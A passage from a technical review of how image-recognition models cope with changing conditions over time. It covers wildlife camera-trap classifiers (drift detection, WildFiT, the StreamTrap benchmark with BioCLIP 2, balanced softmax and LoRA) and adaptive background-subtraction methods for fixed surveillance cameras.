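The ratios ran from 0.52, for a network trained on many wildlife species, to 1.17, for one trained on general images. A high ratio can mean that a network relies heavily on scenery, or that it is poor at telling coats apart. A method built on SIFT, the handcrafted features described in the first section, had a ratio of 0.54, lower than 14 of the 15 neural networks, so it depended less on scenery than most of them in this test. It came fourth on the complete photographs, with an mAP of 0.288 against 0.303 for the best network. None of the networks had further training on jaguars, and all of the scores were low.

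*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports how much accuracy such networks lose at new sites. The researchers trained a species classifier on pictures from 10 camera sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the rates fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so background objects cannot be the whole cause. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from site to site.

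### Separate models for day and night

Even when trained on pictures from the fountains themselves, a model still faces a site that looks very different at noon and at midnight. Moallem and colleagues therefore built one model for day and another for night. Nightfall is a recurring drift, in the first section's terms, and the two models let the system handle it without retraining.

They also chose training pictures by time of capture so that the set covered the shadow patterns of the whole day. A tree's shadow changes length and direction between morning and evening, and the network could mistake a shadow for an animal if no training picture showed a shadow there. Choosing pictures at random might leave some hours with very few examples, especially if animals visit mostly at dawn and dusk.

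At night the cameras light the scene with an infrared flash. The flash always comes from the same place, so the sun's height and the clouds do not affect the shadows. Infrared pictures are grey, so they change less than colour pictures when grass turns from green to brown, and anything beyond the reach of the flash stays black. Night pictures taken two years apart therefore tend to resemble each other more than day pictures do, but they are not necessarily easier to classify. Beery, Van Horn and Perona list dim animals and motion blur among the common difficulties in wildlife pictures, and blur is frequent at night.

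Moallem and colleagues trained the system on pictures from July 2017 and ran it on pictures from 2019. July pictures contain no winter or spring backgrounds, so a gap in accuracy between the two years can reflect a different season as well as lasting changes at the site. The paper's benchmark lists a specificity of 96% for the daytime model (4 false alarms per 100 empty pictures), but its comparison with 2019 implies a starting value of 97.5% (2.5 false alarms). Because the starting values differ by 1.5 points, a change of a point or two in daytime specificity by 2019 would mean little.

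### Comparing a day's background with the training data

Moallem and colleagues built a drift detector on the fact that a trail camera always looks at the same place. It works as follows:

1. Average all the pictures that a site's camera took in one day, pixel by pixel. If an animal 100 shades darker than the ground covers a pixel in 3 of 200 pictures, it shifts the average there by only 1.5 shades, so the daily mean image shows mostly background.
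2. Compare the mean images of new days with those of the training data, using the structure part of the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two pictures are. The scores form a matrix.
3. Apply a threshold of 0.1 to the comparison to decide whether the background has drifted. Moallem and colleagues chose this value after inspecting 602 pairs.
4. If the background has drifted, retrain the model.

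SSIM combines three comparisons, of brightness, contrast and structure. The structure part is

s = (σ_xy + c) / (σ_x · σ_y + c)

where σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the pixel values in the two pictures, σ_xy is their covariance and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without c, this is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when one picture is a brighter or higher-contrast copy of the other, and it is near 0 when their patterns of light and dark are unrelated. An overcast day that dims the whole scene evenly therefore barely alters the score, while a fallen tree or tall new grass lowers it.

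The comparison needs no labels, so an operator can run it every day. People inspected the 602 pairs beforehand to set the threshold. Labelling still takes more work. At 30 seconds per picture, a person would need an hour and 40 minutes to label 200 new pictures for retraining, for each site and each alarm.

The paper reports the retrained model's accuracy on pictures from the same day. That can show that the model has adjusted to the new background, but not how long the adjustment lasts. If the retraining set also includes pictures from that day, the test has the near-duplicate problem described in the first section. A stricter test would retrain the model on the day of the alarm and compare its accuracy over the following weeks with that of an unretrained copy.

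### What an unchanged background can hide

If a new species arrives at a fountain whose surroundings still match the training data, the comparison of backgrounds would raise no alarm, because it averages images to remove the animals. This is a smaller problem for a model that only separates animals from empty scenes than for one that names species, but even the former could miss an unusually small or low-lying animal. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attribute the steep drops in accuracy that classifiers can suffer in a new region to both changed backgrounds and unfamiliar species. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) accompanied a competition on classifying pictures from a new region with a partly different set of species, and it concluded that the methods of the time could not handle both changes together.

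The method is also insensitive to label shift, because the mean images hardly change when animals become rarer.

The structure score may also fail to detect haze or a film of dust on the lens, because both lower the contrast of the whole picture and the score ignores contrast. The lower contrast may still affect the model. In *WiSE-OD*, the infrared detector's detection score collapsed on images with altered contrast.

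False alarms are also likely. If an animal knocks the camera slightly sideways, every edge in the picture moves and the structure score drops, although the model may still classify the new pictures well. At a busy fountain in a drought, animals may stand in the same spot for half the day and become part of the mean image. Surveillance systems have long kept a separate background model for every pixel, a method covered in a later section.

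### Checking accuracy before retraining

*In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar and Guan, 2024) addresses two of these weaknesses. Its system, WildFiT, identifies species on a small computer attached to the camera. It also compares backgrounds, but it matches each new one with the earlier background closest in date that was taken within an hour of the same time of day, so that evening light does not register as drift. A statistical test then compares the distributions of pixel values in the two pictures. This test should detect haze, which the structure score does not.

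A second drift detector checks for changes in the mix of species. After every 100 or so predictions, it uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the model has predicted each species with the frequencies at the last retraining. These counts come from the model's own predictions, so a model that has begun to confuse two species can distort them.

When either detector signals drift, WildFiT measures the model's accuracy under the new conditions and retrains only if accuracy has dropped. To make test pictures, it pastes stored cut-outs of animals onto current backgrounds. The species in each cut-out is known, so nobody has to label the pictures. WildFiT places each cut-out where the animal stood in its original picture and puts nocturnal animals on night backgrounds. It retrains on similar composite pictures.

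Rastikerdar and Guan tested the system on recorded pictures from Tanzania's Serengeti and from Enonkishu in Kenya, at sites absent from the original training data. These are the average accuracies:

| | Serengeti, season 1 | Serengeti, season 4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of training, on the site's first 80 backgrounds | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Also retraining after background drift | 91.1% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
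| Also retraining after drift in the species mix | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Retraining after background drift added 10 to 12 points and the species detector added at most two, so changes in the background seem to matter far more at these sites than changes in the mix of species. The test makes that result more likely, because Rastikerdar and Guan kept only the most frequent species and left out any with too few pictures for both training and testing. The test cannot measure how much accuracy falls when a species missing from the training data appears, and WildFiT would have no cut-out of such an animal to train on.

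Most of the gain comes from retraining repeatedly, whatever the exact timing. Rastikerdar and Guan compared their rule with retraining at fixed intervals on the same kind of backgrounds, a control close to the one the Aalborg experiment lacked. For the same number of retraining rounds, their rule was at most 1.5 points more accurate. Its main benefit was reaching a given accuracy with fewer rounds, which saves battery power.

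Their record from one Serengeti site also shows that the background often changed without harming accuracy. Over 37 days the system checked its accuracy nearly 1,000 times and retrained seven times. Alarms were probably frequent partly because the statistical test can find a significant difference between two pictures that look the same to a person, since each has so many pixels. If every alarm had led straight to retraining, as in the Texas design, the computer would have used far more energy on updates the model did not need.

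## Species recognition at 546 fixed wildlife cameras

WildFiT's record from the Serengeti suggests that an operator can skip many updates without losing accuracy. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, published by Jeon, Tian, Wang and colleagues in March 2026, showed that some updates do more harm than skipping them would. The study followed 546 fixed wildlife cameras through time and measured how well a species classifier did in the next period after training on everything people had labelled so far. At 20 of the cameras, the ordinary way of updating lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%.

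Before 2025, researchers mostly tested wildlife classifiers on pictures from new places. Both the 2018 study of cameras in the American Southwest and the iWildCam competitions held out whole camera sites for testing. This kind of test suits someone who needs a model for a new reserve, but many ecologists keep a camera in one place for years and build up an archive of labelled pictures from it. *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?* has a benchmark with as many cameras and datasets as the 2026 study, and is probably an earlier stage of the same project.

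### How StreamTrap tests a model on the next interval

Jeon and colleagues built their benchmark, StreamTrap, from 17 datasets in LILA BC, an online repository of labelled wildlife pictures. The datasets contain 16.7 million pictures in total. MegaDetector, the general animal detector described in the previous section, drew boxes around the animals. The researchers kept only pictures in which MegaDetector found an animal with confidence above 0.8 and which showed a single species and no people or vehicles. They then kept only cameras with more than 1,000 remaining pictures over at least six months, which left 3.3 million pictures. The cameras are spread over four continents, but one Serengeti project and one New Zealand collection supply 60% of the pictures.

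Each camera's record then goes through these steps:

1. Divide the record into 30-day intervals, and merge any interval that has fewer than 200 pictures with its neighbours.
2. Split each interval into training and test pictures, with all the frames of one burst on the same side and equal numbers of each species in the test set. Leave out any species with fewer than ten pictures in the interval.
3. Train the model on the training pictures from the first interval up to interval j.
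4. Test it on the test pictures from interval j + 1, then move on by one interval and repeat.

The score is balanced accuracy in each interval, averaged over the intervals. The model has access to all the old labels, because ecologists archive them. This makes the test easier than those in many studies of continual learning, which limit how much old data a model may reuse.

Several of these choices make the test easier than a real deployment. The confidence filter removes the animals that are hardest to see, which a deployed system would have to handle or would miss. MegaDetector was trained on some of the same datasets, including the Serengeti pictures, so its boxes are probably better here than they would be at an unfamiliar site. The classifier receives only a crop around the animal, made with a box enlarged by half, so it gets little of the background. In the 2018 study, cropping alone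 halved the error rate at new sites. Every species also has the same number of test pictures, so the score does not reflect changes in how common each species is, such as when a herd of wildebeest moves in and fills nine tenths of the frames.

### Measuring change in the species mix

To measure how much the mix of species changes, Jeon and colleagues defined the Temporal Class Distribution Shift (TCDS). Let p_j(c) be the share of the pictures in interval j that show species c. For a camera with n intervals,

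TCDS = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_j Σ_c |p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c)|

The inner sum adds up the changes in every species' share between two neighbouring intervals, and the outer sum averages them over the whole record. Suppose a camera records 70% impala and 30% zebra in one interval, and 20% impala and 80% zebra in the next. Each share changes by 0.5, so the value is 1.0. It would be 0 if the shares stayed the same and 2 if the two intervals had no species in common. Half the value is the share of pictures that would have to show a different species for the two mixes to match. The study's two example cameras have TCDS values of 0.77 and 0.12, so on average about 39% of the first camera's pictures and 6% of the second's would have to change between neighbouring intervals.

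TCDS measures only label shift, as defined in the first section, so it does not respond to snow, tall grass or a new camera setting. It also rises by chance when an interval has few independent pictures. If two species are equally common all year and each interval holds 40 bursts of five frames, random variation alone gives a TCDS of about 0.18. A value of 0.77 therefore almost certainly reflects a real change, but 0.12 may not.

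### Naming species without training at the site

All the experiments start from BioCLIP 2, a foundation model trained on biological pictures that can classify more than 800,000 species. One of its networks turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x). Another turns a short phrase containing a species' common name into a list w_c of the same length. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which gives a score called a logit:

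η_c(x) = w_c · f(x)

The model predicts the species with the highest logit, so an operator can use it zero-shot, with a list of local species and no labelled pictures.

BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at 162. It averaged 84.3%, against 72.3% for CLIP, a general model of the same type.

These figures apply only when the operator knows which species live at the site. In a further test at ten randomly chosen cameras, Jeon and colleagues replaced the local species lists with all 1,096 names in StreamTrap. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. The accuracy of a model trained on the site's past pictures with the study's improved method, explained below, fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. Training therefore raised accuracy at these ten sites by about one point with the local lists and by 39 points with the full list.

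Knowing in advance whether BioCLIP 2 is good enough for a site would save a lot of labelling. The study tested whether the model's average confidence in its answers could predict this, a signal that a later section examines on chest X-rays. Cameras with higher confidence tended to have higher accuracy, but there were many exceptions. Labelling a small sample is more reliable. About 200 pictures from separate bursts are enough to estimate plain accuracy to within roughly five points, though balanced accuracy needs more if some species are rare.

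### Why ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse

The main comparison used 20 cameras, which Jeon and colleagues chose to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracy.

| Model | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, no training at the site | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all past intervals | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe on all past intervals | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe on all intervals, past and future | 90.4% |

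Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct species and

p_c = exp(η_c) / Σ_k exp(η_k)

is the probability that the model gives to species c. At one camera it took accuracy from 66.0% to 11.4%, and at another from 84.3% to 33.3%. At two others it cost half a point or less.

The loss function is part of the explanation. When a training picture shows species c, training pushes the logit η_c up. When the picture shows any other species, training pushes η_c down in proportion to p_c. The logit of a species the camera has not yet recorded is therefore only pushed down. This happens often with wildlife cameras, because they record whatever passes. On average, the two most common species at a StreamTrap camera supply 71% of its pictures. They have about 4,500 pictures between them, compared with about 49 for the two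 rarest. If the rare species appear in the next interval, balanced accuracy gives each of them as much weight as a common species such as wildebeest.

The training also changes the features. BioCLIP 2's parameters encode differences between thousands of species, and training on a few hundred pictures of impala and zebra does nothing to preserve the differences that separate a serval from a caracal.

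Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even without change over time, which adds to the harm. When Jeon and colleagues trained one model per camera on training pictures from all intervals, including the test period, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the 546 cameras.

The size of the loss depends on the details of the test. Another version of the paper gives different figures for 20 cameras, with 81.9% for zero-shot, 67.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 84.8% for the improved recipe. The order is the same, but ordinary fine-tuning falls 14 points below zero-shot there instead of nearly 23. A gentler training schedule might reduce the loss further. The researchers decided when to stop training using test pictures from the interval before the newest training data, and a model can do well on that interval while getting worse on later pictures.

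### Balanced softmax and low-rank adaptation

The improved recipe changes the loss and limits how much of the network can move. The loss is balanced softmax, which Ren, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2020) to deal with unbalanced training data and a balanced test. If n_c is the number of training pictures of species c, the loss is

L = −log( n_y · exp(η_y) / Σ_c n_c · exp(η_c) )

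Suppose the training set has 900 zebra pictures and 100 hyena pictures, and the model gives both species the same logit for a picture of a hyena. Under the ordinary loss, the hyena's probability is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Under balanced softmax, the probability is 0.1 and the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Training has to raise the hyena's logit well above the zebra's to make the balanced softmax loss small, so each hyena picture produces a larger correction.

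The formula follows from the decomposition of the joint distribution in the first section. The probability of species c given a picture is proportional to P(x | c) · P(c), and in the training set P(c) is proportional to n_c. Because the loss already includes n_c, exp(η_c) only has to match P(x | c), which describes how the species looks and stays the same under pure label shift. At test time the program leaves n_c out, which treats all species as equally common.

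This suits a balanced test better than a real stream, where most reports of a rare species may be false for the reason given in the first section. An ecologist who wants fewer false reports can add the logarithm of each species' expected share to its logit. That requires a reasonable estimate of the current shares, which can be hard to make, as TCDS shows.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the change to the network. A neural network stores most of its parameters in large matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains a small correction beside it:

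W′ = W + B · A

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million numbers. At rank 8, which the study used, B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,024, so training adjusts about 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the number in W. The correction can change the output of W only along eight directions, so it leaves most of the pretrained features intact. Jeon and colleagues applied LoRA to the network's attention layers, which control which parts of a picture the network combines.

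They compared the options at 20 cameras, with models trained on all intervals:

| Loss | Parameters trained | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | All | 85.9% |
| Balanced softmax | All | 85.1% |
| Cross-entropy | LoRA only | 86.0% |
| Balanced softmax | LoRA only | 90.3% |

The paper describes each change on its own as a gain of less than one point, but by these figures balanced softmax alone was slightly worse than cross-entropy. Balanced softmax and LoRA together gained 4.4 points. A plausible reason, which the study did not test, is that the larger corrections for rare species can lead the model to memorise a handful of hyena pictures when every parameter can change, and LoRA leaves too little freedom for memorising. Two other losses for unbalanced data did worse than balanced softmax, and two alternatives to LoRA did worse than LoRA.

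Because these models were trained on all intervals, the comparison gives little evidence about which option copes best with an unknown future. It does show that models learn better from unbalanced data with the recipe. Training on all intervals beat zero-shot at 474 of the 546 cameras with the recipe and at 332 without it. At most of the remaining 72 cameras, training with the recipe scored no more than five points below zero-shot. The researchers traced moderate losses at 16 cameras to blurred or badly exposed pictures. At six cameras the loss was more than ten points, because keeping bursts together had left, for example, mostly daytime pictures for training and night pictures for testing. The Texas fountain system used separate models for day and night to avoid this problem.

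### Where the recipe gains and where it loses

When it learns only from past data, the recipe does worse than zero-shot at five of the 20 cameras in Jeon and colleagues' table, by between one and seven points, although they write that it consistently beats zero-shot. In the other version of the paper, it also does worse at five of the 20, once by almost 12 points.

Four of the five losses were at the six cameras where BioCLIP 2 had been most accurate without any training. At the eight cameras where it had been least accurate, at 56% to 70%, the recipe gained an average of 16 percentage points. Gains and losses at the other 12 cancelled out almost exactly, so the average improvement from 75.8% to 82.2% came from the eight weaker cameras. At a site where BioCLIP 2 already gets three quarters of the species right, an operator can expect little gain from updating the model and may lose some accuracy.

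The case for updating is even weaker when the test includes rare species, which are often the reason for installing the cameras. At the ten cameras used for the longer species lists, the researchers added the species with fewer than ten pictures per interval to the test. Zero-shot accuracy was then 73.1%, and the recipe trained on past intervals scored 73.4%. The recipe trained on all intervals dropped to 66.8%, although it had been the best of the three without the rare species. The researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to the common species.

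The recipe trained on all intervals reached 90.4%, eight points above the recipe trained on the past (82.2%). Jeon and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to change between intervals, but the model trained on all intervals also learns from more pictures, some of them from the same weeks as the test pictures. Keeping bursts together does not remove the advantage of this overlap in time, because a herd that grazes in front of a camera for an hour sets off many bursts in the same light, and the turtle study in the first section showed how much same-day pictures help. A fairer comparison would limit both models to the same number of training pictures and leave out training pictures from a week or two on either side of each test interval.

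### Correcting a model after training

The study then tried three corrections to the recipe that need no further training. In logit calibration, the program adds a constant γ to the logits of the species in a set A, which contains those that were absent or very rare in the latest interval:

answer = the species c with the highest η_c(x) + γ · 1[c ∈ A]

The term 1[c ∈ A] is 1 if species c is in the set A and 0 otherwise. Suppose a picture gives wildebeest a logit of 2.1 and aardvark, which the camera has not recorded lately, a logit of 1.6. With γ = 0.8, the aardvark logit rises to 2.4 and the model predicts aardvark. This offsets the lowered logits of absent species, but it also mislabels every wildebeest picture in which wildebeest leads aardvark by less than 0.8. The right value of γ depends on how often aardvarks will appear, which nobody knows in advance.

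Weight interpolation mixes the parameters of the original model, θ, with those of the fine-tuned model, θ′:

θ(α) = α · θ + (1 − α) · θ′

At α = 1 the result is BioCLIP 2 as downloaded, and at α = 0 it is the fully updated model. With LoRA, the two models differ only by the correction B · A, so mixing them gives W + (1 − α) · B · A, the same correction at reduced strength. WiSE-OD, the infrared benchmark in the section on Aalborg, used the same method.

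The remaining correction is to keep the models from all earlier intervals and choose one for each new interval. A model from last October may suit this October better than one from this September, because seasons recur.

Jeon and colleagues tested the corrections at 50 further cameras:

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Improved recipe, past intervals only | 79.8% |
| With weight interpolation | 83.2% |
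| With logit calibration | 83.7% |
| With the best model from any interval so far | 86.1% |
| With the best of the three corrections at each camera | 86.7% |
| Improved recipe, all intervals | 87.0% |

Nearly the whole gap seems to close, but the researchers chose the values of γ and α, and the earlier model, that scored best on the test pictures. They say that these figures are upper bounds and that nobody could choose the values this way in a real deployment. Choosing by the test score raises the score even when the choices are equally good. If ten models each recognise 80% of pictures and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 88% on average on a test of 50 pictures. Models that share most of their training data make many of the same mistakes, so the effect here is smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the 6.3 points gained by choosing among earlier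 models.

The same problem affects another finding, that at least one correction made up the shortfall wherever the recipe had fallen below zero-shot. Setting α = 1 gives back the zero-shot model, so a search that includes this value and keeps the best result cannot score below zero-shot. The 50 cameras are also a favourable selection, because the researchers chose them from sites where training on all intervals had beaten zero-shot.

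Weight interpolation has the best chance of working without tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues described it in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) and found that a fixed equal mix came within 0.4 points of the best possible mix, on average, across ImageNet and five altered versions of it. Those collections contain photographs of everyday objects, with many examples per class. Checking whether an equal mix would keep most of the 3.4 points at the wildlife cameras needs no retraining.

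### Stopping the updates early

Labelling every month is expensive, so an operator might hope to update the model for only the first half year. Jeon and colleagues tried this at eight cameras with more than a year of records. They stopped updating after a given share of the intervals and tested the frozen model on all the later ones.

| Share of intervals used for updating | Balanced accuracy afterwards |
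|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| First 25% | 73.1% |
| First 50% | 77.8% |
| First 75% | 82.7% |
| All | 84.9% |

The study concludes that accuracy generally improves with more updates. In these figures, however, a few early updates left accuracy lower than no updates did, and updating helped only in the second half of the record. This fits the explanation given above for the early harm, since a model trained on one dry season has learned from many examples of a few species and none of the animals that arrive with the rain.

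The rows are hard to compare because each model was tested on a different period. The model that stopped updating at 75% of the record was tested on the last quarter, while the model that stopped at 25% was also tested on the two quarters in between. If the last quarter was easy at several of the eight cameras, the models that stopped later would look better for that reason alone. No intervals remain after the last update, so the bottom row must come from a different calculation, probably the usual one in which the model keeps updating and is tested on the next interval each time. Scoring all five models on the last quarter would separate the value of the updates from the difficulty of the period, as Yao and colleagues did in Wild-Time when they compared models of different ages.

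### Predicting whether an update will help

The operator could decide after each interval whether to update the model, rather than stop updating at a fixed point. When interval j ends, the operator has the old model, all the earlier labels and the new, unlabelled pictures. The operator can either label the new pictures and retrain, or use the old model for another interval. The right decision is the one that gives higher accuracy in interval j + 1.

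Jeon and colleagues collected such decisions from 80 cameras. Half favoured updating and half favoured skipping. One method updated the model when its average confidence on the new pictures fell below a threshold. Another updated it when the distance between the new pictures and the earlier ones in CLIP's features exceeded a threshold. Both thresholds came from running zero-shot BioCLIP 2 on the same pictures.

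| Rule | Where updating was right | Where skipping was right |
|---|---|---|
| Always update | 89.6% | 65.3% |
| Always skip | 64.6% | 86.2% |

A wrong decision lowered accuracy in the next interval by 21 to 25 points. Overall accuracy was 75.9% with the confidence method, 76.4% with the feature method and 77.4% with random choice, while always choosing correctly would have given 87.8%. Both methods made the right decision in 47% to 48% of cases, no better than chance.

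It makes sense that both signals fail, because they measure how far the new pictures differ from the old ones, while the value of an update depends on whether later pictures will resemble the new ones. If zebras pass through for three weeks in May, the pictures will look unusual and both signals will trigger an update. If the zebras are gone by June, the update will have trained the model on animals that no longer appear and made it less likely to predict the ones that do. WildFiT, in the previous section, had an easier task because it only checked the current model under current conditions.

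The researchers chose to split the two kinds of decision equally, but an operator who needs a simple rule has to consider the real proportions. With the figures in the table, always updating does better than always skipping if at least 46% of updates help. At cameras where BioCLIP 2 is already accurate, the share of updates that help may well be lower.

An operator who has already paid for labels and retraining can keep the old model in case the new one does worse. Early in the next interval, the operator could label 50 pictures from separate bursts and run both models on them. This would usually reveal a difference of 20 points, and the operator could go back to the old model if it does better.

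## Surveillance cameras that update their own model of the background

The wildlife classifiers needed new human labels for every update, but surveillance systems have updated themselves without labels since the 1990s because they solve a simpler problem. In a step called background subtraction, the program decides whether each pixel shows the permanent scene (the background) or something passing through (the foreground). Later stages track or classify the foreground patches. Because the camera does not move, the program can keep updating its model of the background from each pixel's recent values.

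Background subtraction is also a good test of whether handcrafted or learned features stay accurate longer in a changing scene, because researchers have run methods that use each kind on the same videos.

### The case for handcrafted and for learned features

Engineers know how a handcrafted feature will behave before they install it. A local binary pattern, for example, records whether each neighbour of a pixel is brighter or darker than the pixel itself. If a pixel has the value 100 and two neighbours have 120 and 80, the pattern is "brighter, darker". When the sun comes out and doubles all three values, the pattern stays the same, as it does under any change of light that preserves their order. This holds at every site and in every year. An engineer can also work out when it fails, for instance when the edge of a shadow falls between a pixel and its neighbour. A method built on such features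 can have very few settings and no training images that could go out of date.

Learned features are useful because no simple formula can ignore all the ways a real scene changes and still respond to a pedestrian. On the Aalborg harbour front, people were brighter than the ground in winter and darker in summer, which reverses the binary pattern along their whole outline. At night, headlights brighten one patch of road and leave the next dark. A neural network can learn from examples to ignore such changes, provided the training images vary enough. The Aalborg detectors were trained only on February images and did badly in April and August.

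The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a training set can cover the conditions a camera will encounter over several years. Comparisons between the two kinds of method are also often confounded, because most handcrafted surveillance methods update continuously and most neural networks are frozen after training. A difference in accuracy may come from the updating and not from the features.

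### A mixture of Gaussians for every pixel

Stauffer and Grimson (1999), in *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking*, used the simplest feature, the pixel's colour. A single average colour would fail wherever a pixel alternates between two surfaces, such as a leaf and the sky behind it, so they described each pixel's recent values with three to five Gaussians (bell curves). Each Gaussian has a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight ω, which estimates the share of recent frames it accounts for. Each pixel's weights add up to 1.

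For each new value X of a pixel, the program goes through these steps:

1. Look for a Gaussian whose mean lies within 2.5 standard deviations of X. If there is one, X matches it.
2. If nothing matches, delete the least probable Gaussian and put a new one in its place, with mean X, a large variance and a small weight.
3. Update every weight with ω ← (1 − α) · ω + α · M, where M is 1 for the matching Gaussian and 0 for the others. The learning rate α is a small number that the operator sets.
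4. Move the matching Gaussian towards the new value, with μ ← (1 − ρ) · μ + ρ · X and σ² ← (1 − ρ) · σ² + ρ · (X − μ)². The rate ρ is α multiplied by the height of the bell curve at X.
5. Sort the Gaussians by ω/σ and take them from the top until their weights add up to more than a threshold T. These Gaussians are the background. The pixel is foreground if X did not match any of them.

The ratio ω/σ is high for a surface that appears often and varies little, such as pavement, and low for the coat of someone walking past. If a pavement pixel has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 4, the program treats values from 110 to 130 as pavement. A pixel in deep shade usually varies less, so its range is narrower, which helps the program find dark objects there.

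The threshold T determines how many surfaces can count as background. If a pixel shows sky in 60% of frames and a leaf in 40%, then with T at 0.5 only the sky is background, and the program flags the leaf every time it swings into view. With T at 0.7, both are background.

The program processed 11 to 13 small frames (160 by 120 pixels) a second on a workstation of the time. It had been recording tracks at five scenes for more than 16 months, day and night, through rain and snow, and Stauffer and Grimson did not have to change α or T. In one ten-minute test it tracked all 33 cars and 34 people that entered the scene, although it merged a few that overlapped and counted two objects twice. The paper gives no accuracy for the beginning and end of the 16 months, so the error rate may have changed over that time.

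### How long a person can stand still

A person who stops walking eventually becomes part of the background. Suppose that the pavement's Gaussian has a weight of nearly 1 when someone in a dark coat stops on that pixel. The coat doesn't match the pavement, so the program creates a new Gaussian for it. From then on the pavement's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − α in every frame. After n frames it is (1 − α)ⁿ, and once it falls below T, step 5 has to add the coat's Gaussian to reach the threshold. The person disappears from the foreground after about

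n = ln T / ln(1 − α)

frames. With α = 0.005 and T = 0.7, this gives 71 frames, or about three seconds at 25 frames a second.

| Learning rate α | Frames until the person joins the background (T = 0.7) | Time at 25 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18 | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.005 | 71 | 3 seconds |
| 0.001 | 356 | 14 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 3,567 | 2 minutes 23 seconds |

An operator who wants to detect loiterers would choose a slow rate. But when a cloud covers the sun and every pixel changes value, the new values have to qualify as background in the same way as the coat did, and until they do, the camera raises a false alarm across the whole picture. The table also gives the length of this false alarm. At the slowest rate, the camera would be useless for more than two minutes after each sudden change of light. Stauffer and Grimson report that their system settled within 10 to 20 seconds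 of quick changes in cloud cover, and they list floodlights and partly cloudy, windy days among its main difficulties.

Gradual changes of light cause a related problem. If a pixel brightens by 10 grey levels a minute and the mean follows at rate α, the mean trails the true value by about 1 level at α = 0.005. At α = 0.0001 it would trail by 67 levels, far outside the range of 10 that the pavement's Gaussian accepts. With the published formula the mean follows even more slowly, because α is multiplied by the height of the bell curve. That height is at most 0.1 for a single grey value between 0 and 255 and a standard deviation of 4. Even at α = 0.005, the mean would then trail by more than 10 levels, and the program would have to start a new Gaussian. Stauffer and Grimson note that the learning rates for mean, variance and weight could be set separately, which would avoid this.

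Changing T does not remove the trade-off. Lowering it to 0.5 keeps the person visible for 138 frames instead of 71, but then the swaying leaf triggers alarms.

The pavement's Gaussian stays in the mixture while the person covers it, so if the person leaves after five seconds, the program immediately classifies the pavement as background. After about ten seconds, the coat's weight alone exceeds 0.7, and the pavement no longer counts as background (assuming that the two Gaussians have similar variances). The bare pavement then shows up as a foreground object for up to three seconds after the person leaves.

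### Keeping old Gaussians for longer

The limit on the number of Gaussians causes another kind of forgetting. At a busy pixel, the program may delete the Gaussian for a surface that will reappear, such as the road under evening lamplight. *Concept Drift Challenge in Multimedia Anomaly Detection* (Kumari, Choudhary and colleagues, 2022) removes the limit. Its method adds a Gaussian whenever no existing one matches, merges Gaussians that overlap heavily and lets unused ones fade.

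They tested it on faces instead of background pixels. The test sets contain images of three screen characters whose actors grew up on camera, including 3,637 images of Jake Harper from the television series *Two and a Half Men* that span about eleven years. A pretrained face network turned each image into a list of numbers, a further step reduced each list to 20 numbers, and the mixture modelled the shortened lists. The learned features stay fixed, and only the mixture changes over time. The anomaly score of a face is 1 minus the weight of the Gaussian it matches.

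In the main comparison, each model first processed early images of Jake and ten faces of strangers. It then processed four of the strangers in turn, 40 times each, and then the first of the four again. When limited to four Gaussians, the ordinary mixture had deleted that first stranger and gave him a score of 1, the same as for a face it had never processed. It kept him with a limit of five, but needed six when Kumari and colleagues added a fifth stranger. The version without a limit gave a score below 1 with both four and five strangers. On three public face collections, the number of Gaussians in this version rose at first and then levelled off, so memory use did not keep growing.

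With the learning rate of 0.01 used for Jake's images, a stranger's weight reaches about 0.33 after 40 images and falls to about 0.10 during the next 120. By this calculation, the returning stranger would score about 0.9, which is still close to 1. Weights fade at the same exponential rate in both versions. At a camera that records 25 frames a second, the weight of last night's lamplit road would be practically zero by morning. The following evening, its Gaussian would need as many frames as a new one to qualify as background. Keeping separate models for day and night, as the Texas fountain system did, avoids this because the night weights do not fade during the day.

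Kumari and colleagues also trained models on increasingly large portions of each character's images and tested them on the last sixth. Both frozen and self-updating models accepted more of the test faces as the training images extended closer to the test period. This is weak evidence about drift, since each step also added training data. The test contained only the character's own face, so a model that accepted every face would have scored perfectly.

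### What the CDnet 2014 leaderboard measures

CDnet 2014 is the largest and most widely used benchmark for background subtraction. It has 53 videos in 11 categories, such as night traffic, camera shake, bad weather and moving water, and people have labelled the pixels of many frames as foreground or background. The usual score is the F-measure, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The overall score is the average over the categories.

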